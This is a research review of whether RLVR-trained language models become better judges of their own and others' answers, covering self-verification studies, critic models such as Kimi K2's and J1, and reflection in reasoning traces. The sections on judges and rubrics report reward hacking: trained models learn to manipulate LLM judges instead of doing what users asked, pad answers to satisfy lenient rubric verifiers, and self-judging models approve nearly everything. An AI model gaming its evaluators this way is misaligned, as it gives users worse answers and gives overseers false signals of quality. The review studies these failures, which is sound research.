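Comparing judges before and after training can mislead in two ways. First, the gap shrinks as answers improve, even if the judge stays the same. With 90% of answers right and the same acceptance rates, the gain in the example would be only 6 points. Second, most studies report the share of verdicts that are right, and a judge that approves everything gets exactly a share *a* of its verdicts right. A model that always approves its own answers will therefore seem to become a better judge whenever it gets better at answering.

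### Rewarding answers and rewarding verdicts

Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the same math problems in two ways. One was ordinary RLVR, and the other rewarded the model only for correctly judging its own solutions. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so always giving the same verdict would earn only half the reward. They also discarded problems that the model never solved.

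They ran both kinds of training for 1,000 steps on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, then asked the models to judge math solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model size | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

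Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at answering does not make a model correspondingly better at judging. The results for the two smaller models support this, but in the largest, answer training added 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 from verdict training. Perhaps larger models learn more about judging from solving problems, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The solutions being judged also came from another model, so the table doesn't measure self-checking. Chen and colleagues did track how well the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own solutions, and answer training didn't improve that either.

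Training on verdicts, however, did produce good answers. At every model size, average accuracy on six math benchmarks was within 1.5 points of that from answer training, and the 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens as its answer-trained counterpart. Chen and colleagues think the model had learned to check when something was wrong and to skip pointless checks. To test this, they gave models partial solutions with mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1. Answer training helped models recover only marginally. The models trained on verdicts recovered far more often than the others, so checking skill can improve even as traces get shorter.

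In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge their own solutions. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on math, rewarding either the answers alone or both the answers and the models' verdicts on them. Results are averaged over five math benchmarks.

| Model size | Reward | Answers right (%) | Verdicts right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None (base model) | 1.1 | 20.2 |
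| | Answers | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| | Answers and verdicts | 24.4 | 74.5 |
| 3 billion | None (base model) | 14.1 | 25.3 |
| | Answers | 32.5 | 35.8 |
| | Answers and verdicts | 33.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | None (base model) | 17.5 | 50.5 |
| | Answers | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| | Answers and verdicts | 42.9 | 69.2 |

Answer training raised the share of right verdicts for the two smaller models, but this may not mean they became better judges. After training, the share of right verdicts at every size was only three to five percentage points above the share of right answers, as one would expect from a model that approves nearly everything it writes. The 7-billion-parameter base model did not approve nearly everything before training, so answer training may have made it less critical of its own work.

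The high scores after verdict training are also partly misleading. On AIME problems, 75.0% of the largest model's verdicts on its own answers were right, but it could have scored up to 87.5% by rejecting every answer, since only 12.5% of them were right. The MATH500 results are better evidence of skill. There, 74.8% of its answers and 83.8% of its verdicts were right, so it scored higher than it would have by approving or rejecting everything.

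Answer rewards can improve verdicts when the answer depends on them, as in *S²R*, where a bad verdict could cost the model its reward.

### Judging its own answers and those of other models

Lu and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks, from Sudoku to exam questions in the social sciences. They compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. After post-training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers, and their verifier gain on their own answers fell. They also became better at judging answers from other model families.

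The fall may have causes other than a loss of checking skill. Qwen3's accuracy rose by 35.4 points on average, which automatically shrinks the gain. Its remaining mistakes were probably also harder to spot, since the model had often checked its work while solving the problem. Judging improved on answers from other families, which are a fairer test because they stayed largely the same. But post-training covers much more than math and code, so this improvement can't be attributed to RLVR on verifiable tasks.

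Models also seem more likely to miss errors made by similar models. Lu and colleagues found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers one model accepted from the other. A model is most similar to itself, so even if training makes it a better judge in general, it may still approve its own mistakes.

Verifier gains also varied by subject and were larger on math and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge. Song and colleagues had earlier found that most base models could not improve on information-retrieval questions by judging their own answers.

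### Judging the answer or the reasoning

*To Mix or To Merge* comes closest to testing whether judging skills learned in math carry over to other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then trained five copies of it with RLVR, each in one area: math, coding, science, following instructions or using software tools. They trained a sixth model on all five areas together. They also merged the five specialists into one model by combining their weights.

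Each model then judged its own responses in two ways. In *answer-only* judging, it saw the question and its final answer. In *trace* judging, it saw the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether that reasoning was enough to support a correct answer. The model was instructed not to solve the problem and to reject whenever it couldn't tell.

The table shows results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. "Accuracy" is the percentage of the model's own responses that were correct, and the other columns give its judging scores.

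| Model | GPQA accuracy | Answer-only | Trace | IFEval accuracy | Answer-only | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 42.7 | 48.3 | 73.4 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
| Math | 58.5 | 60.9 | 56.2 | 80.6 | 77.8 | 64.2 |
| Tool use | 46.1 | 55.1 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.5 |
| All five together | 53.6 | 55.9 | 42.6 | 93.5 | 80.5 | 27.5 |
| Merged specialists | 57.6 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 92.6 | 91.0 | 79.1 |

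Math training improved the model's answers to science questions without making it a better judge of them. Its accuracy in answering them rose by 15.8 points, so a judge that approved every answer would have improved by the same amount. Answer-only judging improved by 12.6 points, which is therefore weak evidence of better judgment. Trace judging got 17.2 points worse, going from far better than giving the same verdict every time to slightly worse than approving everything. On IFEval, where accuracy hardly changed, both kinds of judging got worse.

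Across nine models, average accuracy correlated at 0.63 with answer-only judging and at −0.53 with trace judging. The positive correlation may again partly reflect models that approve too much. The negative correlation depends heavily on two models. Recalculating it from the published averages gives about −0.35 without the model trained on all five areas, and −0.16 without the tool-use model as well.

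They also tried to explain why the better way of judging depends on the task. The final answer to a math problem may be a single number, which is little help to a judge that isn't allowed to solve the problem, whereas the trace may reveal a mistake. This fits their results on AIME problems, where the model before RLVR scored 72.9 when judging answers and 91.8 when judging traces. For instruction following, they argue that traces mislead the judge. For example, the judge may approve a trace's plan to write exactly three bullet points even though the response contains four.

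That explanation doesn't fit the lowest score in the table. The model trained on all five areas scored only 27.5, even though 93.5% of its responses followed the instructions. Wrongly approving bad responses can account for at most 6.5 points of error, so the model must mostly have rejected good ones. It may have done this because it was told to reject when uncertain, and a plan alone doesn't guarantee that the response will follow it. Another possible reason is that the marking program counted any verdict it couldn't read as a rejection. The researchers attribute the collapse to interference between the training areas, and the merged model, which was about as accurate, avoided it. But they used only one wording for each kind of judging, so it's unclear how much of the collapse was a loss of skill and how much was excessive caution or bad formatting.

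The tool-use model is the most encouraging case. Its trace-judging score rose from 73.4 to 81.1 on science and from 72.3 to 88.5 on instructions, although its RLVR covered neither. Better answers can't explain much of this gain, because the model's accuracy on GPQA and IFEval changed little. The researchers think tool use teaches a model to monitor its own work because it must respond to the result of each step. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the number of steps while keeping the tasks the same. Better compliance with the judging instructions could also explain part of the gain.

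### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

All these tests have answer keys, and most involve reasoning that a judge can examine. A bare fact gives a judge much less to examine. *The Future of Facts* distinguishes three reasons why judging may be easier than answering. First, some problems, such as Sudoku, are easier to check than to solve. Second, people and models can recognize good writing that they couldn't produce, and developers rely on this when they use critics to reward open-ended work. Third, a fact may be easier to recognize than to recall. To answer "What is the capital of France?", the model must retrieve a name, while "Is Paris the capital of France?" supplies the name, so the model only has to judge whether it is right. Both questions may draw on the same stored association, but a weaker association seems to be enough for recognition.

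The researchers tested this directly by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease." The models learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall fell sharply, while recognition declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher accuracy. Checking could therefore help with facts that a model has half learned or partly forgotten.

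Recognition was less reliable when a fact changed. The researchers replaced the answer in the training sentences with a new one and continued training. The models then recalled the new answer, but still accepted the old one when asked to verify it. Repeating the check wouldn't help, since no training sentence had marked the old answer as now wrong.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, on facts such as past basketball scores. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the right score 50% of the time. When given a score to verify, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, then by the formula above, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right, 37 points higher than its recall rate.

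It probably wouldn't do so well in practice, because the researchers made the wrong scores by randomly changing real ones by up to ten points, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one its memory already favors. If GPT-5.4 accepted its own wrong scores as readily as its right ones, the gain would disappear. Results on the weekly US song charts suggest that familiar errors are harder to reject. Both model families were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held the same chart position in a nearby week than if it was picked at random from the top ten.

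More reasoning helped little. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, its average recall across basketball scores, stock-market prices and lottery numbers stayed at 45%. It accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but also more false ones (39%, up from 36%). The smaller GPT-5.4 mini changed more, accepting 91% of true statements, up from 71%, and 57% of false ones, up from 46%. Both models' verdicts became slightly more accurate, but mostly because the models accepted more statements.

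## Critics trained on checkable answers and used to grade open-ended work

Developers who use reinforcement learning to improve a model's essays can get the rewards from a reward model, as Yin and colleagues did, or from a *critic*, a language model that grades or compares responses. If learning to solve math problems also made a model a better critic of essays, developers could train the critic on problems with known answers and then use it on tasks without them. At least one company uses this idea in its training.

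### How Kimi K2 grades its own responses

In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model of the same name. Moonshot trained K2 with RLVR on math, code and other verifiable tasks. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 grades itself:

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns to judge responses from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
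2. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to an open-ended prompt.
3. K2 then acts as the critic and compares the responses in pairs, using written rubrics. Some rubrics express the general values of the assistant, some aim to stop the model from gaming the reward, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. Unless a rubric is mandatory, the critic can weigh it against its own sense of quality.
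4. The comparisons produce a ranking, and training makes the higher-ranked responses more probable.
5. Meanwhile, K2 also attempts tasks with verifiable rewards. Moonshot uses these attempts, whose results are known, to keep updating the critic.

Moonshot's researchers describe updating the critic on verifiable tasks as a "transfer learning process" that "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data". For example, the critic might learn to rank a sound derivation above a flawed one, and they hope it will then do the same with arguments in an essay.

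K2 did well on open-ended work. It scored 85.0 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, a newer version of the chat benchmark mentioned earlier, while the best of six competing models scored 72.8. It also ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous responses. But many parts of the training could have contributed to these results. In its main results, *Kimi K2* compares the finished model with its competitors but not with a version whose critic never learned from verifiable tasks, so we can't tell from the scores whether that learning improved K2's open-ended work.

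Updating the critic could also help without any transfer from math to essays. As K2 improves, its responses become less like the ones its critic learned to judge, and any training on recent responses might keep the critic up to date. To separate the two explanations, Moonshot could train three copies of K2, with one critic left unchanged, one updated on new preference data, and one updated on verifiable tasks. Readers could then compare the copies' essays without knowing which copy wrote which.

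Some parts of an essay resemble math more than others. A critic trained to check calculations may well catch a wrong percentage, but it's harder to see how it would learn to tell whether an ending is moving. Moonshot didn't rely on transfer to check factual support either. It trained a separate judge to detect factual claims unsupported by the material the model was given, and used the judge's verdicts as another reward.

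### Using a model as a critic without training it to judge

A simpler test of transfer is to take a model trained on math and code, use it as a critic, and see whether the models it grades improve. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Soft-SVeRL*. They started with Command R7B, Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning on math and code, and used reinforcement learning to teach it to follow instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points that mention Paris.

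DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, and a critic judged whether the response satisfied each item. The reward was the share of items satisfied. The table shows IFEval scores, which a program computes.

| Critic during training | IFEval after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.9 |
| Fixed copy of the starting model | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0 |
| Rule-checking program | 87.2 |

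Command R7B gained nothing when a copy of itself was the critic, so whatever it had learned about checking from math and code was not enough to grade bullet points. As critics, the two gpt-oss models, open reasoning models from OpenAI, provided most of the gain that a perfect checker would have. They are larger than Command R7B and were trained differently, and the table doesn't show which difference mattered. Dash and colleagues didn't test Command R7B as a critic before its math and code training, so that training may have improved its checking without making it good enough. Command R7B had also learned by imitation, which transferred worse than reinforcement learning in Huan and colleagues' experiments.

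In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a much wider range of requests. They used Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode as the critic, without training it to judge, and measured progress with scores from gpt-oss-120b. The models in training soon earned higher scores from Qwen3-4B, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose only a little.

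The same experiments contain some evidence in favor of transfer. When Qwen3-8B compared two responses without reasoning first, it agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 79.8% of pairs. With reasoning, it agreed on 85.0%, again without any training as a judge. So a style of reasoning that developers teach mostly on math and code seems to help somewhat with open-ended comparisons. (The two models may also agree more when both reason because they reason in similar ways, whether or not people would share their verdict.)

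### Turning preferences into questions with a known answer

Developers can also make judging a verifiable task. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *J1* by constructing pairs of responses in which one was worse by design. They had a language model write altered versions of 17,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and used a response to each altered prompt as the worse response to the original. For example, if a user had asked for a poem about autumn, the worse response might be a poem about winter. They added 5,000 competition math problems, where the worse response was a solution with a wrong answer.

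The judge reads both responses, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, so ordinary RLVR can train it. Judges often favor a response because of its position, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders. In a stricter version, the judge earned the reward only if it was right both times. The bias remained even in their larger judge, which has 70 billion parameters and changed its verdict on 21.9% of one benchmark's pairs when the order was reversed.

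The table compares that judge with its starting model and with DeepSeek-R1, which is almost ten times as large. "R1-distilled Llama" is the same starting model trained to imitate R1's outputs. The first two columns come from a benchmark called PPE. In one, the better response is the one a chatbot user voted for, and in the other, the one with the correct answer. The remaining three columns come from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in several categories.

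| Judge | Human votes | Correct answers | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 65.9 | 65.7 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 89.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 66.1 | 71.1 | – | – | – |
| J1-70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 97.4 |

J1, which is much smaller than R1 and was trained on 22,000 pairs, beat it by more than five points on difficult chat and on safety, but lost to it on reasoning and on pairs with a correct answer. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that J1 is better at judging non-verifiable tasks. J1's win on chat suggests that what R1 learned from math and code did not fully transfer to judging chat, and that part of that skill has to be learned from chat.

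R1 is ahead by 1.7 points on the human votes, which complicates this conclusion. RewardBench also favors J1 slightly, because the researchers used it to choose which version of their model to report. The worse responses in J1's training data were answers to a different prompt, so J1 mainly learned to notice when a response misses what the user asked for. That is useful, but it may not help much in predicting which of two adequate replies people will prefer.

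Learning to judge correctness also did little to improve the 70-billion-parameter model's predictions of human votes. J1's training raised its score by 7.2 points on pairs with a correct answer but by only 0.4 on human votes. Imitating R1 raised the two scores by 5.4 and 0.2 points. J1's training helped more with human votes at 8 billion parameters, where it raised the scores by 4.5 and 3.9 points. The larger model may already have been close to the limit on human votes, because people often disagree about which reply is better. A reward model from DeepSeek that gives a score without reasoning reached 68.3 on human votes, about the same as R1.

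None of these results isolates transfer from math, because J1 was trained on chat and math pairs together. Whitehouse and colleagues varied the reward, the prompt and the form of the verdict, but not the mix of subjects. Training a judge on the 5,000 math pairs alone and testing it on human votes would have been a direct test.

### What models learn from a judge

A judge that does well on a fixed set of comparisons may still be a poor source of rewards, because a model in training can learn to exploit it. DeepSeek's model did this with preference-based rewards. Liu and colleagues studied the problem by using gpt-oss-120b's scores as the "gold standard" for quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, from 0 to 9, on a wide range of requests. They then trained other models with these smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

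Some of the judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned in two stages. They imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

The reward is 1 when a judge's score exactly matches the gold score and 0 when it is off by nine points, the largest possible error. This is RLVR applied to judging, with the gold score as the known answer. A third group of judges went through the reinforcement learning without first imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

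The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect, and what happened to the gold scores of models trained under that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Models' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | stayed low or fell |
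| 4B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

Agreement was a poor predictor of what happened in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet models learned to get nearly perfect scores from it while their gold scores fell. The two versions of the 4-billion-parameter judge differed by less than one point in agreement but had very different effects. Access to the gold judge's reasoning seems to have mattered more than being rewarded for the right verdict. J1 also learned only from rewards for its verdicts, so we can't infer from its benchmark scores how reliable it would be as a source of rewards.

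Longer reasoning also improved the judges' agreement, from 79.9 with about 43 tokens of reasoning to 86.0 with about 200 and 89.3 with almost 1,000. Models exploited the judge with the shortest reasoning more severely than the one with medium-length reasoning.

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the model had learned to manipulate the judges instead of doing what users asked. The gold judge gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers revised its instructions to warn against this. The smaller judge had presumably picked up the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning.

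The manipulation also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this small model scored 89.6, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2. K2's 85.0 came from the same benchmark. Nothing suggests that K2 earned its score by manipulation, but human votes are better evidence of good writing than another model's score.

This is a different kind of failure from anything in math, where a program that checks whether the final answer is 3 will reject 1 regardless of what else the response contains. A critic that reads the whole response can be influenced by anything in it, and practice at checking math solutions may not prepare it for responses designed to get a high grade from it.

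### Errors in applying a rubric and gaps in the rubric itself

K2's critic relies on written rubrics, which break a vague question about quality into more specific ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on open-ended questions in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards from a verifier, a model that decides whether a response meets each criterion in a rubric. The verifier was either GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, or gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verifiers' decisions.

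Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress at each step was false. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, so a better verifier helped a great deal but still made many mistakes.

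The mistakes were of three kinds, each accounting for roughly a third of the total:

- The verifier credited a response that met only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required drugs.
- It treated something as stated when the response had only implied it.
- It accepted a related idea, or a response on the same general topic, in place of the specific claim that the criterion required.

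The two verifiers made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. All three come from reading too generously, which resembles the tendency of models to approve their own wrong math answers. Another candidate verifier, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37.1% of all medical criteria and wrongly rejected only 1.0%. It belongs to the Qwen3 family, whose solutions nearly always contained checking phrases in Lu and colleagues' count, so a strong checking habit in one setting is no guarantee of strict judgment in another. (It may have judged the criteria without reasoning first.)

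Even with a perfect verifier, a rubric can't list everything that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare responses from before and after training with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

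The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned avoiding errors or unwanted content, so a model could raise its score by adding material. Its responses did become longer and contained more incorrect claims. The panel's preferences came from models, not doctors or scientists. The panel members had matched human graders reasonably well on individual criteria, but that doesn't establish that people would share their overall preferences.

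Training a critic on verifiable tasks, as Moonshot did for K2, might make it stricter about whether a response meets a criterion, which resembles checking a step in a proof. The training is much less likely to help it detect that an important criterion is missing. K2's critic has some protection because it can weigh rubrics against its own judgment, but this makes the quality of that judgment more important, and the judgment came at least partly from preference data.

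### Training a model to check its own open-ended work

Checklists can make a critic more reliable by giving it smaller questions. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, when gpt-oss-20b judged whole responses, it recognized only 47.7% of those that followed every instruction. When it judged one instruction at a time, it recognized 87.3% of the instructions the response followed. The share of failures it recognized also rose slightly, from 66.2% to 71.7%.

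Averaging the answers helps as well. With K checklist items, the reward is

R = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where each v is 1 if the critic says that the response satisfies the item and 0 if not. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4. If the errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), or 1/16 with four items. The drawback is that a response that satisfies three of four instructions earns 0.75, even if the user needed all four. The errors may not be independent either, since a generous critic is likely to be generous about every item.

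Dash and colleagues then had one model both write and judge the responses, with both abilities changing during training. The model could increase its reward by writing better responses or by judging more leniently. It became more lenient, and its IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. The researchers attribute the drop to the judge collapsing into approving almost everything.

Three additions prevented the collapse: practice judging examples with known labels, practice judging the model's own recent responses, and a penalty for approving items in responses that had failed overall. Accuracy then reached 77.0% after 100 steps, with eight judgments per item. This was an improvement over the starting point, but well below the 82% or more that the model reached with gpt-oss critics after longer training. A program can check every instruction in IFEval, so the experiment doesn't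 show whether the method would work on an essay.

K2's design avoids this collapse because its critic ranks responses against each other, so rating them all higher would not change the ranking. The updates on verifiable tasks may also keep the critic accurate, as the labeled examples did here, which could make them valuable even if no skill transferred from math to essays. However, ranking doesn't prevent manipulation. Liu and colleagues also trained a model under a reasoning judge that compared pairs, and the model learned to manipulate that judge too.

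Another way to train checking directly is to reward a critic when its comments lead to a better revision. In math, a program can mark the answer before and after the revision. For an essay, a person or another model has to judge whether the revision is an improvement. If a model judges, the critic could learn to recommend whatever raises that model's scores, such as more detail, even when it doesn't improve the essay. Training the writer and critic together could make this worse, because both would adapt to the same scoring errors.

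The need for these methods is only modest evidence against automatic transfer, because developers would probably train critics on the work they are meant to judge even if training on math had already helped a good deal. Stronger evidence is that every critic here that worked well had training data from outside math and code. K2's critic started from preference data, J1 was trained on chat as well as math, and Liu and colleagues' most effective judges were trained to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning about ordinary requests. The copy of Command R7B came closest to a critic without such data, and it produced no improvement. But that was one small model, and nobody has yet reported the same test with a large model before and after RLVR on math and code alone.

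## How often checks in written reasoning change the answer

A reasoning trace often states an answer several times before it ends. Researchers can count how often checking changes the answer by comparing the answers before and after each check. They have done this mostly on math problems.

### Counting changed answers in math

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, recorded the answer from every line of a trace that gave one. It only had to recognize answers, not solve the problems. For example, if a problem asks for the last three digits of a number and a line gives the number as 7,000,456, the recorded answer is 456. Human annotators examined 426 of the recorded answers and found that 94% had been recorded correctly.

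Kang and colleagues treated everything between two successive answers as one reflection, and sorted reflections by what happened to the answer:

| Before | After | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The pattern was similar in models trained with reinforcement learning and those trained to imitate other models' traces.

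Even a perfect checker could produce these numbers, so they don't show that checking is useless. Suppose 90 of 100 first answers are right, and a perfect checker goes over each answer five times. The first round corrects the ten wrong answers, and the other 490 checks confirm right ones. Only 2% of the 500 checks are corrective, although checking has removed every mistake. Confirming a right answer is also a success, since changing it would have made it wrong.

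A better measure of checking skill is the share of wrong first answers that checking corrects. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, which gained the most from checking of the eight models. The "net repair" column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong, so it slightly understates repairs if checking also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

| Problem set | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Net repair (%) | Answers stated per trace | Tokens after first answer |
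|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2 | 4.3 | 3,676 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9 | 3.7 | 3,705 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 14 | 5.8 | 3,472 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28 | 6.1 | 3,326 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67 | 6.9 | 2,345 |

On MATH500, the easiest set, checking seems to have fixed two thirds of the wrong first answers. This is probably an overestimate, because about 6% of the recorded answers were faulty and only 7.8% of first answers were wrong. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it had stated an answer, and it scored 94.4% on MATH500. Compared with that score, the later checks still fixed about half of the mistakes. On the two AIME sets, checks fixed very few mistakes, perhaps because a model that can't find the right approach to a hard problem is no better at finding it on a second look.

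Checking after the first answer raised the eight models' accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, averaged over the five sets, and used 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens.

Six of the eight models also checked more often on easier problems. Mistral's Magistral-Small, for example, stated an answer 9.3 times per trace on MATH500 but only 3.9 times on AIME 2024. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty, as one would expect if checking were mostly a habit and not a response to doubt. But all eight models spent fewer tokens after the first answer on MATH500 than on either AIME set, and brief checks may be enough for easier problems.

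### What models learn from traces with more checks

Kang and colleagues also tested what a model learns from traces that contain many checks. They took correct traces from Qwen3-8B and cut them off after the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate each version, using the same number of training tokens for each.

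Models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later checks for only 0.3, although the training also taught the models to check more, adding an average of 5,636 tokens of reflection per trace. When the traces came from DeepSeek-R1, later checks contributed 1.15 of 3.8 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it get new problems right the first time.

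Training on more examples of successful correction made no clear difference to how often the models corrected their mistakes. The researchers varied the share of training traces in which a check corrected a wrong answer, from 0% to 100%, to test whether the models had learned little about correction because most checks in their training data only confirmed an earlier answer. At every share, the next answer after a wrong one was right 5–6% of the time for Llama and about 4–5% of the time for Qwen.

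Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later checks grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Both models had already learned to write long traces, so they may have had less left to gain from checking.

### Checks on intermediate steps

All of these counts begin at the first stated answer, so they miss earlier corrections, such as when a model catches an arithmetic slip halfway through its working. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, counted checks anywhere in the trace. They had GPT-5 label each step of traces from four reasoning models on math problems. Often a third or more of the steps were reflective, and the share was highest on MATH500 for every model.

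Long and colleagues divided reflective steps into *rethinks*, where the model changes its approach, and *rechecks*, where it verifies an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40–58% of reflective steps. Most rechecks confirmed the earlier result, but roughly 5–15% found an error. That share is several times the corrective share that Kang and colleagues found, which suggests that models catch more of their mistakes while working than after reaching an answer. The two figures aren't fully comparable, though, because Long and colleagues count a recheck as corrective if GPT-5 judges that it exposed a mistake in an intermediate result, even if the final answer stays wrong.

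These corrections are rare but improve accuracy slightly. Long and colleagues used a small classifier to detect the start of a recheck, then inserted a sentence into the trace stating that the result needed no further checking. Doing this for every detected recheck shortened the traces by 11–13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When the inserted sentence was just "No need to check", the model sometimes responded by starting another check.

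They then blocked only the rechecks that were likely to be useless. For each new recheck, the system looked up the 30 most similar ones in a collection of past traces and blocked it if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. Accuracy changed by less than a point for all three models, and traces were still 8–9% shorter. So the kind of math involved is at least a rough guide to which checks won't matter. The models evidently don't make much use of this, since they keep checking routine steps.

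### Changes of approach

In DeepSeek's "aha moment," the model rethought the problem and restarted its derivation. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for similar moments in more than a million traces. They used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 and Llama models on math, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. GPT-4o then marked the traces in which the model switched strategies partway through.

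Such shifts occurred in only 6.31% of traces, and those traces usually ended in a wrong answer. In math, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without, but in crosswords it was right more often with a shift (20.1%) than without (9.6%). Its overall accuracy, 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without, is a misleading comparison because about five sixths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way.

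Models may shift approach more often on problems they find hard, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also compared attempts at the same problem. In math, attempts with a shift were still about eight percentage points less likely to be right. In crosswords, they were about three points more likely to be right, but the difference was not statistically significant. The math result doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model has more reason to shift when an attempt is going badly, and such an attempt might have failed anyway.

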